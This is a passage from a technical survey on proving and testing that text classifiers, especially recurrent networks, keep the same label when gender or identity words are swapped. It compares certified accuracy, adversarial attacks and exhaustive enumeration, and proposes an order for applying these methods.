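After the special training, δ was 0.0003, while the vectors' coordinates spanned a range of 3.43. With ordinary vectors, "male" and "female" were 0.758 apart and no sentence passed. With the special vectors, a transformer with 8 blocks (successive processing layers) passed on 45 of 50 sentences (90%), and one with 10 blocks passed on 6 (12%). Both transformers were 88% accurate.

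Chen and colleagues say the score may be lower because deeper networks are harder to verify or because this one is unfair. For the exchange of "male" and "female", 88 runs of the 10-block model, one on each version of the 44 uncertified sentences, would show which explanation is right, but they do not report such a test.

The 90% figure is also less precise than it looks. The paper describes the 50 sentences, 25 from each income class, both as held-out data and as a selection from the training set. Even if they are a fair sample, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for 45 out of 50 is 78% to 97%. Many sentences are also close to the threshold δ. By the radii that Chen and colleagues list, 48 sentences would pass at δ = 0.00029 and 44 at δ = 0.00035.

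The certified rate depends on which words are used to set δ. Here δ comes from the 50 nearest neighbours of "male" and of "female", which include "deer", "busch" and "gonzales" but not every gender word in the sentences. The census sentences contain phrases such as "relationship is Husband", but "husband" and "wife" are 0.0006 apart, twice δ. The published 90% therefore doesn't cover replacing "husband" with "wife", although it does cover replacing "female" with "deer". With δ at 0.0006, only 39 of the 50 sentences would pass.

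This method has nearly the same effect as hiding the words. If all gender words were at exactly the same point, their vectors would act as a learned filter that replaces each word with the same placeholder, and no sentence would need verification. With the words 0.0003 apart, the zonotope proof only has to show that the transformer does not magnify a tiny difference, and for the 10-block model it mostly failed to show even that.

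Chen and colleagues defend keeping gender terms because models trained without them reached only 82% and 83% accuracy, compared with 88% for the model with special vectors. They take this as a sign that gender can play a legitimate role in the prediction, but their own certificates make that doubtful. On a certified sentence, "male" and "female" provably lead to the same label, so the difference between the two words cannot be what makes the prediction correct. Leaving out gender terms may have removed other information, such as the fact that a "husband" is married. Nearly identical vectors preserve that information, and so would a placeholder. Chen and colleagues compared their model only with models that lacked the terms entirely. Comparing it with a model given placeholders would show whether the special vectors have any advantage.

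### No certificate yet for a recurrent network

Five arXiv searches in early December 2026 found no sound certificate for attribute substitution on an LSTM, a GRU or a state-space model. One may exist in unpublished work or under another name. Several results combine some of the parts such a certificate would need.

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) uses data close to this topic. A small experiment in its appendix trains a linear state-space model with eight state values on 10,000 comments from Civil Comments, labelled for toxicity. A penalty keeps the state from amplifying earlier differences. When every coordinate of every word vector could move by 0.0001, interval bounds certified 59% of the correctly classified comments with the penalty and 41% without it. At 0.001, they certified 26% with the penalty and 0.3%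 without it. A shift of 0.0001 is smaller than the average distance between a word and its misspelling, so these certificates do not cover replacing "gay" with "straight".

The same model would allow an exact certificate for any word list. In a linear model the final score is a sum with one term per word:

```
score = Σ_t  C A^(T−t) B u_t  +  D u_T
```

Here u_t is the vector of word t, T is the length of the text, and A, B, C and D are fixed matrices. Each word adds an amount that depends only on the word and its position, so a verifier can find the highest and lowest scores one position at a time, as in the last step with planes. Such a proof would be sound and would certify every stable text. But the restriction to sums is severe, because a word such as "not" could never reverse the effect of the word after it.

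*COFT* (2026) addresses fairness in language models that generate text by limiting how far the model's next-word probabilities can differ from a counterfactual set. This is a weaker property than an unchanged label. The table compares the most closely related results.

| Work | Model | Change considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | LSTM | none, compares group rates | statistical limit on the difference |
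| Bouri and colleagues | LSTM | synonyms | robust accuracy, apparently from attacks |
| Xie and Alanwar | Mamba, minGRU, LSTM, GRU | small vector shifts, synonyms | proof of an unchanged label |
| Thapliyal | linear state-space model | small vector shifts | proof of an unchanged label |
| Chen and colleagues | transformer | gender words | proof of an unchanged label |
| *COFT* | language model | counterfactual probabilities | limit on their difference |

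Work on tables of personal data has gone further. Zhang and Sun start with a network that a verifier has proved fair for all inputs, then randomise the sensitive feature during training so that the average update does not make the output depend on it. On six datasets, every person in the test data received the same outcome when the sensitive feature changed, and accuracy was about 0.8% below that of ordinary training. The proof covers only the expected update; for an actual update, they limit the probability of a large deviation. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) alters a trained network until a verifier finds no unfairness on a chosen repair set, even with several protected attributes at once. Gender has its own column in a table, so it is clear what to vary, but in a text someone has to decide which words carry it.

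### Exchanges that change the right answer

A certificate for attribute substitution assumes that every version of a text has the same correct label, which can be false for hate speech. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues give the example of a post telling Mexicans to go back to their countries. If "Mexicans" is replaced with "Hispanics", the post remains the same kind of hate speech. If it is replaced with "women", the post makes little sense, and the researchers consider the label changed.

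Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, measured how often exchanging gender or identity words leaves the rest of a text's meaning intact. Two language models judged each edit by comparing the original text with the altered version. In biographies of surgeons and nurses, where the edits changed pronouns, gendered nouns and the first name, both models accepted 93% of 1,561 edits. In Civil Comments, where a fixed rule exchanged identity terms, both accepted 13% of 762 edits in one direction and 29% of 400 in the other, or fewer than one in five overall.

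The judges accepted an edit only if they also found no other major change of meaning and no loss of fluency, and an exchange can fail these tests without affecting toxicity. "Muslims fast during Ramadan" becomes false if "Christians" replaces "Muslims", but both sentences are harmless and a toxicity classifier should pass both. The acceptance rates may therefore exaggerate the problem for toxicity labels. Part of the difference may come from the editing method, since a language model rewrote the biographies while a mechanical rule altered the comments. Agreement among the judges was only poor to moderate.

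A common remedy is to remove implausible word swaps from the substitution set. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues keep an altered text only if GPT-2 assigns it a probability at least as high as the original's. When annotators chose which of two swaps better preserved a post's hateful meaning and likelihood, they agreed with GPT-2 in 63% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

The rule has a further weakness for certificates. It can exclude a pair of texts in at most one direction, because one of the two is always at least as probable as the other. When the original post is about Mexicans, the rule drops the less probable version with "women". But if someone submits the version with "women", the post about Mexicans enters its substitution set, and certifying that version would require both texts to have the same label. This hardly matters in training, because people seldom write the less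 probable version. A guarantee for arbitrary texts would need a rule that excludes the pair in both directions.

Another remedy is to use texts for which people have confirmed that the label is the same for every group. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, used HateCheck, a collection of short test posts that includes 421 templates worded identically for seven groups. Four language models classified them with balanced accuracy of at least 95%, but swapping only the group changed the verdict in 10.5% of the hateful templates for Hy4 Preview, 6.2% for DeepSeek Flash, 2.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.9% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

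Most of the inequality concerned women. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. "I really can't stand women like you" was classified as personal dislike, while the same sentence about other groups was classified as hateful. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap. Unequal treatment therefore persists even where the correct answer is indisputable. For these templates, seven runs per sentence would be enough to determine whether a classifier is stable.

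### Proxies and missing words

A certificate covers only the listed words, not other signs of a person's group. First names are the easiest of these to cover, because they can be added to the list. Audits that Wang and Song cite found that deployed classifiers flag African American English too often, but dialect is harder to cover because no word-for-word substitution turns one dialect into another. A tester could write several complete versions of a sentence and run the classifier on each, but the proof would cover only those versions. Pruksachatkun and colleagues mention a similar difficulty with religion, where "Christmas tree" has no exact counterpart in other faiths.

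Topics and life histories can also act as proxies for gender. A biography that mentions a women's college suggests the subject's gender even after every pronoun has been changed. Balanced training data may help. Klein trained simple linear classifiers to predict occupation from the internal states of language models. When gender and occupation went together in 90% of the training data, classifiers with nearly equal accuracy reacted very differently when gender was swapped. For one language model, the swap moved the score by 9% to 42% of the distance between the scores for surgeons and nurses, depending on the classifier. With balanced data, the average shift among the most accurate classifiers was at most 8% of that distance.

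If gender no longer predicts occupation in the training data, mentioning a women's college should not help to predict it either, so balancing may weaken unlisted proxies. But Klein's edits changed only explicit gender words and names, so this effect is untested. Balancing also provides no proof for any single text.

Word lists also distort the statistics. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) assigns 1,000 court documents to groups by searching for 40 gender words and 23 words for ethnicity or minority status. The gender list puts 931 documents in the protected group and leaves 69 for comparison, while the ethnicity list puts 136 in the protected group and leaves 864.

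Documents without a listed word are stable by definition, because their substitution set contains only the original text. If the calculation included all 1,000 documents, 86.4% would automatically be certified for ethnicity, whatever the classifier did with the rest. Certified shares should therefore count only texts that contain at least one listed word, as Garg and colleagues did when they averaged their substitution gap.

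Anyone can read the word list, add missing words and repeat the proof, but word distances are harder to inspect. In Chen and colleagues' vectors, "wizard" and "witch" remained 0.054 apart, about 180 times the threshold, although both words were on the lists used to train the vectors.

### Stable errors and unequal groups

A label can stay the same when a protected attribute changes and still be wrong. Zhang and Sun begin training from networks that are provably fair for every possible input, but these networks are 75.4% accurate on the census data, about the same as predicting a low income for everyone.

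Chen and colleagues' toxicity experiment is more troubling. The aim was to keep a toxic comment's label unchanged when its author replaces one offensive word with another, and the model met this goal on half of the test sentences. The paper's examples of toxic terms include "gay", whose trained vector lies within 0.0034 of the vector for a common insult. Such a certificate can guarantee that the classifier treats "gay" like an insult, which is the fault that fairness certificates are meant to rule out.

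Pruksachatkun and colleagues count a prediction only if its label is correct, which excludes wrong predictions that stay the same under substitution. When one label is rare, it also helps to report each label separately, as Thapliyal does for the linear model. Without the penalty, interval bounds certified 41% of all comments at the smallest shift in the table, but the rate was 43% for harmless comments and only 24% for toxic ones.

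A classifier can give correct and stable labels on most texts and still have gaps between groups. On Jigsaw, ordinary BERT had a certified accuracy of 95.0% but the largest total gap in the table, 0.553. The ordinary convolutional network had a smaller gap but a certified accuracy of only 27.0%. These certificates cover synonyms, but tests that swap group terms show a similar mismatch. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained BERT on posts from the network Gab to give similar scores when one group term replaced another from the same category, such as race. The standard deviation of false positive rates across groups fell from 6.6 to 0.2. However, score differences rose from 1.99 to 2.24 on template sentences whose label should depend on an adjective and not the group term, and the F1 score fell from 73.3 to 62.1.

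Some gaps arise because groups appear in different texts. In Wang and Song's study, the differences in false positives between groups largely disappeared when the comparison used identical templates. The differences came mostly from reclaimed slurs, insults that members of a group use for themselves, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. A classifier could therefore treat all groups equally in the shared templates and still wrongly flag speakers who reclaim slurs more often. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) adds that the same level of classifier confidence can correspond to different accuracies in different groups. A moderation service that sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers would then miss more mistakes about some groups than about others.

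Both properties therefore need measuring. *FairNVT* (2026) measures both for a BERT classifier on Bias in Bios. It reports group rates and steadier predictions when gender words change, but it tests this stability without proving it. Training can also target both properties. Pruksachatkun and colleagues combined interval bounds with instance weighting, which gives some training comments more influence so that identity terms no longer predict toxicity. The total gap on Jigsaw fell to 0.165, the smallest they measured, and certified accuracy for synonyms rose to 94.2%, but the AUC dropped to 0.889, the lowest of their nine convolutional networks. Combining interval bounds with either of two other methods did much worse than interval bounds alone. The gap was 0.459 when they removed the gender direction from the word vectors, and 0.473 when they trained against a second network that tries to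 guess the group.

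## Certified figures beside the results of testing

A classifier's worst-case accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. The gap between the two depends mostly on whether the network was trained with the certification bound in its loss. The table compares them for synonym substitutions and typing errors. Nobody appears to have published both figures for substitutions of protected-attribute words on a recurrent network.

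IMDB contains film reviews, often hundreds of words long, and SST (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank) contains single sentences from reviews. "Interval" means training with interval bounds, "augmented" means adding randomly altered copies of the training texts, and "adversarial" means training on damaging changes that an attack finds during training. The rows from 2019 are historical results on small networks. All figures are percentages of test texts.

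| Study | Network, training | Texts, changes | Clean | Certified | Under attack | Every version run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, 2019 | LSTM, ordinary | IMDB, synonyms | – | 0.0 | 6.9 | – |
| | LSTM, augmented | IMDB, synonyms | – | 0.0 | 33.0 | – |
| | LSTM, interval | IMDB, synonyms | – | 63.0 | 64.7 | – |
| | Convolutional, ordinary | IMDB, synonyms | 89 | 0.1 | 7.9 | – |
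| | Convolutional, interval | IMDB, synonyms | 81 | 74.2 | 75.0 | – |
| Huang and colleagues, 2019 | Convolutional, ordinary | SST, up to 3 synonyms | 84.8 | – | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| | Convolutional, interval | SST, up to 3 synonyms | 81.7 | – | 77.2 | 76.5 |
| | Convolutional, ordinary | SST, up to 3 typos | 79.8 | – | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| | Convolutional, adversarial | SST, up to 3 typos | 79.0 | – | 74.9 | 25.8 |
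| | Convolutional, interval | SST, up to 3 typos | 74.2 | – | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Xie and Alanwar, 2026 | LSTM, ordinary | IMDB, synonyms | 89.4 | 0.0 | 61.5 | – |
| | GRU, ordinary | IMDB, synonyms | 90.7 | 0.0 | 58.5 | – |
| | minGRU type, ordinary | IMDB, synonyms | 86.0 | 0.0 | 58.5 | – |
| | minGRU type, interval, first recipe | IMDB, synonyms | 67.6 | 52.3 | 67.3 | – |
| | minGRU type, interval, later recipe | IMDB, synonyms | 83.7 | 75.0 | – | – |

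ARC (2021) fits the same pattern. It certified under 5% of sentences for an ordinary LSTM and more than half for an LSTM trained with its bounds.

### Nothing proved, much left standing

Xie and Alanwar attacked their ordinarily trained networks with a greedy search, which went through the replaceable words in order of their influence on the score and replaced each with the substitute that most reduced the correct label's lead. After two passes, a wider search tried combinations of substitutes at the 20 most influential positions, keeping the five best candidates at each stage. Under these attacks, the LSTM still classified 123 of 200 reviews correctly, and the GRU 117. Interval bounds certified none of the 1,000 reviews in the main test.

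The proof and the attack both failed on those 123 reviews, so the LSTM's true worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to about 61.5%. The upper figure comes from only 200 reviews and is uncertain by about seven points either way, so we can't tell from the three-point difference between the LSTM and the GRU which is more stable.

A missing certificate is therefore not evidence of unfair treatment, although each of these reviews would count against the LSTM under Chen and colleagues' fairness score. A more accurate verification method might certify many of the 123 reviews without any change to the network, or none of them if a better attack could find substitutions that change the LSTM's prediction on every one.

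The upper limit varies greatly between networks of the same type, so a figure for one LSTM is a poor guide to another's. The limit was 6.9% for Jia and colleagues' ordinary LSTM and 61.5% for Xie and Alanwar's from 2026. Jia and colleagues used a genetic search, which keeps a population of 60 altered reviews and recombines them over 40 rounds. Both groups drew up to eight substitutes per word from counter-fitted vectors, but Jia and colleagues also used a language model to remove implausible ones, which should have made their LSTM harder to break. The strength of the search doesn't obviously explain the gap either, since Xie and Alanwar ran a genetic search of the same size on the reviews that had survived and it broke none of them. The two LSTMs differ in their design and word vectors, but the cause of the gap is unclear.

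Most attribute substitutions would not leave such a wide range. A comment with five gendered words, each with one alternative, has only 32 versions, so running the classifier on all of them gives an exact answer.

### What attacks miss

Huang and colleagues could test every version because they limited the number of changes. They also ran an attack called HotFlip, which uses the network's gradients to choose the change that should damage the prediction most, and compared its results with those of the exhaustive check.

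With synonyms, the ordinary network's accuracy was 71.3% under attack, close to its true worst-case accuracy of 69.8%. With typing errors, where a sentence could have more than a million versions instead of about five thousand, accuracy was 36.5% under attack but only 10.3% when every version was checked.

The adversarially trained network shows most clearly how testing can overstate robustness. It withstood the HotFlip attack on 74.9% of sentences but classified only 25.8% correctly under every allowed combination of typing errors. In the 49.1% that make up the difference, some combination caused a mistake, but HotFlip did not find it. The network had trained on examples generated by HotFlip, so it may have learned to resist that attack more than typing errors in general. On news texts with up to two typing errors, it withstood the attack on 85.5% and was correct under every combination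 on 81.6%.

Some of the missed changes were simple. Replacing "provides" with "gives" at the end of one sentence changed its label from positive to negative, and replacing "fails loudly" with "fails aloud" changed a label from negative to positive.

The same doubt applies to augmentation, a common remedy for unequal treatment of identity words. Jia and colleagues added four randomly altered copies of each training review, which raised the LSTM's accuracy under attack from 6.9% to 33.0%, but its certified accuracy stayed at zero. The network may have become more stable, or it may only have become harder for the genetic search to break, and we can't tell which from these two figures.

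### The price of a narrow range

Training with interval bounds brings the two limits close together. The gap is 1.7 points for Jia and colleagues' LSTM and 0.8 points for the convolutional network. In Huang and colleagues' test with typing errors, the attack on the interval-trained network found a damaging version wherever one existed, so both figures are 73.1%.

Jia and colleagues examined the texts that their attack could still break, and the results suggest why attacks do better on interval-trained networks. The interval-trained convolutional network had given the correct label more than 70% confidence on the original review in only 14% of these cases, compared with 92% for the ordinary network. The attack on the interval-trained network also either succeeded after changing a couple of words or failed altogether. The network's remaining errors are mostly on texts close to the threshold,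 where a short search is enough to find them.

Certified training lowers accuracy on unaltered texts. The convolutional network's clean accuracy on IMDB fell from 89% to 81%. It reached only 86% even on its training reviews, below the ordinary network's accuracy on unseen reviews, so the loss doesn't look like overfitting. Adding layers or widening them did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might recover some of the lost accuracy.

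Whether the guarantee is worth the lost accuracy on unaltered reviews depends on the training. Xie and Alanwar certified 75% accuracy for their later minGRU-type networks, well above the 58.5% that an ordinary network of the same type kept under attack. The training therefore improved worst-case accuracy, while lowering accuracy on unaltered reviews by about two points. Their first recipe did much worse. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell to 67.6%, and the certified 52.3% is below what the ordinary network kept under attack, so the figures do not show that the training improved worst-case accuracy.

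A narrow range can also come from a useless classifier. The LSTMs that gave every review the same label under the first recipe had a clean accuracy and a certified accuracy of 47.4% each. Their accuracy under attack was 46.0%, lower only because it was measured on the first 100 reviews.

Averages over training runs can hide this problem. Xie and Alanwar also fine-tuned three GRUs with a bound for endlessly repeated context. Two became constant classifiers, with certified accuracies of 52.6% and 47.4%. The third kept a clean accuracy of 89.4% but had a certified accuracy of 0%. The average certified accuracy, 33.3%, is not representative of any of the three. To interpret a certified fairness figure, readers need the clean accuracy of the same run and the share of its predictions that go to each label.

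### What testing covers that proofs do not

Testing needs only a classifier's outputs, so it also works for language models with billions of parameters, for which the available bounds would be uninformative. A tester can also use counterfactuals that no word list describes, such as a biography rewritten for a person of another gender, with a new first name and natural grammar.

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues at Meta (2026) collected about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. They labelled a pair "invariant" if both prompts call for the same response, "dependent" if they call for different ones, and "agnostic" if either is acceptable. A certificate for attribute substitution treats every text as invariant unless somebody removes the exceptions beforehand.

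They then trained a small language model to be more helpful through reinforcement learning, in which a second model, the reward model, scores its answers. They started from a language model that had seen no references to people during fine-tuning, so it treated the groups much alike. After 1,000 steps of ordinary training, its answers were more helpful, but its yes-or-no decisions differed more between groups than those of any other language model they trained. The reward model was part of the cause, because it gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt mentioned a white or male person.

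One remedy penalises differences between the next-word probabilities under the two prompts. It did well on yes-or-no decisions, but the free-form answers still diverged, often because the network inserted remarks about the person's group. A better remedy exchanges the demographic words and then scores both answers under the same prompt, so that any bias the reward model has towards one prompt cancels out. All the remedies slowed the growth of the differences, but none restored the initial equality.

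An LSTM that only labels comments does not have this gap between forced choices and free answers, because it outputs only a label and a score. The deterioration during further training does matter, because a certificate is valid for only one set of weights. After any retraining, someone has to repeat both the proof and the tests.

### Compared with a paraphrase

A test that finds changed answers doesn't establish why they changed. *Compared to What?*, a study from May 2026, adds a control by pairing each gender swap with a language model's paraphrase of the text, which alters about the same share of tokens (words or parts of words) without changing the meaning.

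One study used 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. Swapping the gender changed an 8-billion-parameter model's answer in 14.9% of cases, and paraphrasing a sentence changed it in 14.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%. That difference of 1.4 percentage points was statistically significant, but it is much smaller than a reader would infer from the 7.4% alone.

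They also repeated an earlier experiment with 100 patient descriptions and three triage questions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. They tested two changes to gender and two to writing style on two models, using five measures of change. Only five of the 120 comparisons with a paraphrase were significant. All five involved emotional language on the smaller model. With only 100 descriptions, the test could easily miss a difference of a point or two, so the result doesn't show that gender has no effect.

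A gender swap needs to be compared with a paraphrase that changes a similar amount of text. On one triage question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of text altered by the paraphrases rose from 5% to 60%. A light swap would look harmless compared with a heavy paraphrase, and a heavy swap would look worse than it is compared with a light paraphrase.

This control compares the effect of changing gender words with the effect of paraphrasing, whereas a certificate requires only that the label stay the same when the attribute word changes. On the exam questions, the smaller model gave a different answer to about 137 of the 919 when the patient's gender was changed, and each of these violates equal treatment even if a paraphrase would have had the same effect. The control helps in choosing a remedy. If synonyms and gender words disturb a classifier equally, it needs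 to be more stable in general, and removing gender information from its word vectors is unlikely to be enough.

The recurrent network that changed its prediction for 4.6% of biographies after a pronoun swap violates equal treatment in the same sense. A tester could check whether the problem is specific to gender by replacing the same number of other words in each biography with synonyms and counting how many predictions change.

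### When a small gap hides a real one

Conversely, a low rate of changed labels does not prove equal treatment. *Compared to What?* also tested language models on classifying people as professors or nurses from their biographies. Across 4,472 biographies, gender swaps changed the label given by the larger model, Qwen3-32B, only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did, so the model looks almost unbiased by that measure.

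The researchers then fitted a simple regression to the scores:

```
score after the swap − score after the paraphrase  =  β · d + error

d = +1 for a swap to female, −1 for a swap to male
```

The score is the logit for "professor" minus the logit for "nurse". β was about −0.49, so compared with a paraphrase, changing a biography to female lowered the score by about half a unit on average, and changing it to male raised it by the same amount. The effect is too consistent to be due to chance.

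Few labels changed because the scores were widely spread, with a standard deviation of about 15 to 20, and a shift of 0.5 can only change a label whose score is within 0.5 of the threshold. If the scores followed a normal distribution centred on the threshold with a standard deviation of 17, about 1.2% of biographies would lie that close on the relevant side. With a standard deviation of 2, which a less confident classifier might have, the same shift would change about 10% of labels.

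Ma and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of labels changed in each commercial sentiment service they tested. Paraphrases might have changed as many labels, or the changes might reflect a systematic shift in the scores that left most labels the same.

Like a test that compares only labels, a certificate that guarantees only an unchanged label can miss changes in the score. Where moderators rank comments by score, the tester should also examine the scores or require a certificate that limits how much they can change.

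### An order of use

For a recurrent classifier and a fixed list of attribute words, it makes sense to start with enumeration, which shows definitively whether a text passes or fails and accounts for rounding in the deployed network. It also provides the scores of all versions without extra computation, and these can reveal a systematic shift. If a text has too many versions to run, the next step is an attack. If the attack finds a damaging substitution, the text fails and no bound can certify it. It is better to use a search that played no part in training the network. Bounds are for texts that have too many versions to run and for which the attack finds no damaging substitution.

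Suppose a tester examines 1,000 comments and can afford 10,000 runs for each:

| Step | Comments examined | Proved stable | Label changes | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run every version | 1,000 | 900 | 40 | 60 |
| Attack | 60 | 0 | 15 | 45 |
| Compute bounds | 45 | 30 | 0 | 15 |

In this invented case, 930 comments are stable, 55 are not and 15 remain undecided, so the share of stable comments is between 93.0% and 94.5%. If the network was an ordinary LSTM, bounds alone might have certified almost none of the comments. An attack alone would not have proved any comment stable.

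The last two steps should change places for a network trained with interval bounds. Jia and colleagues needed five seconds to compute certificates for 1,000 reviews with their convolutional network, and more than three hours to attack the same reviews. If most texts will get a certificate, it is quicker to compute the bounds first and attack only the texts that don't get one.
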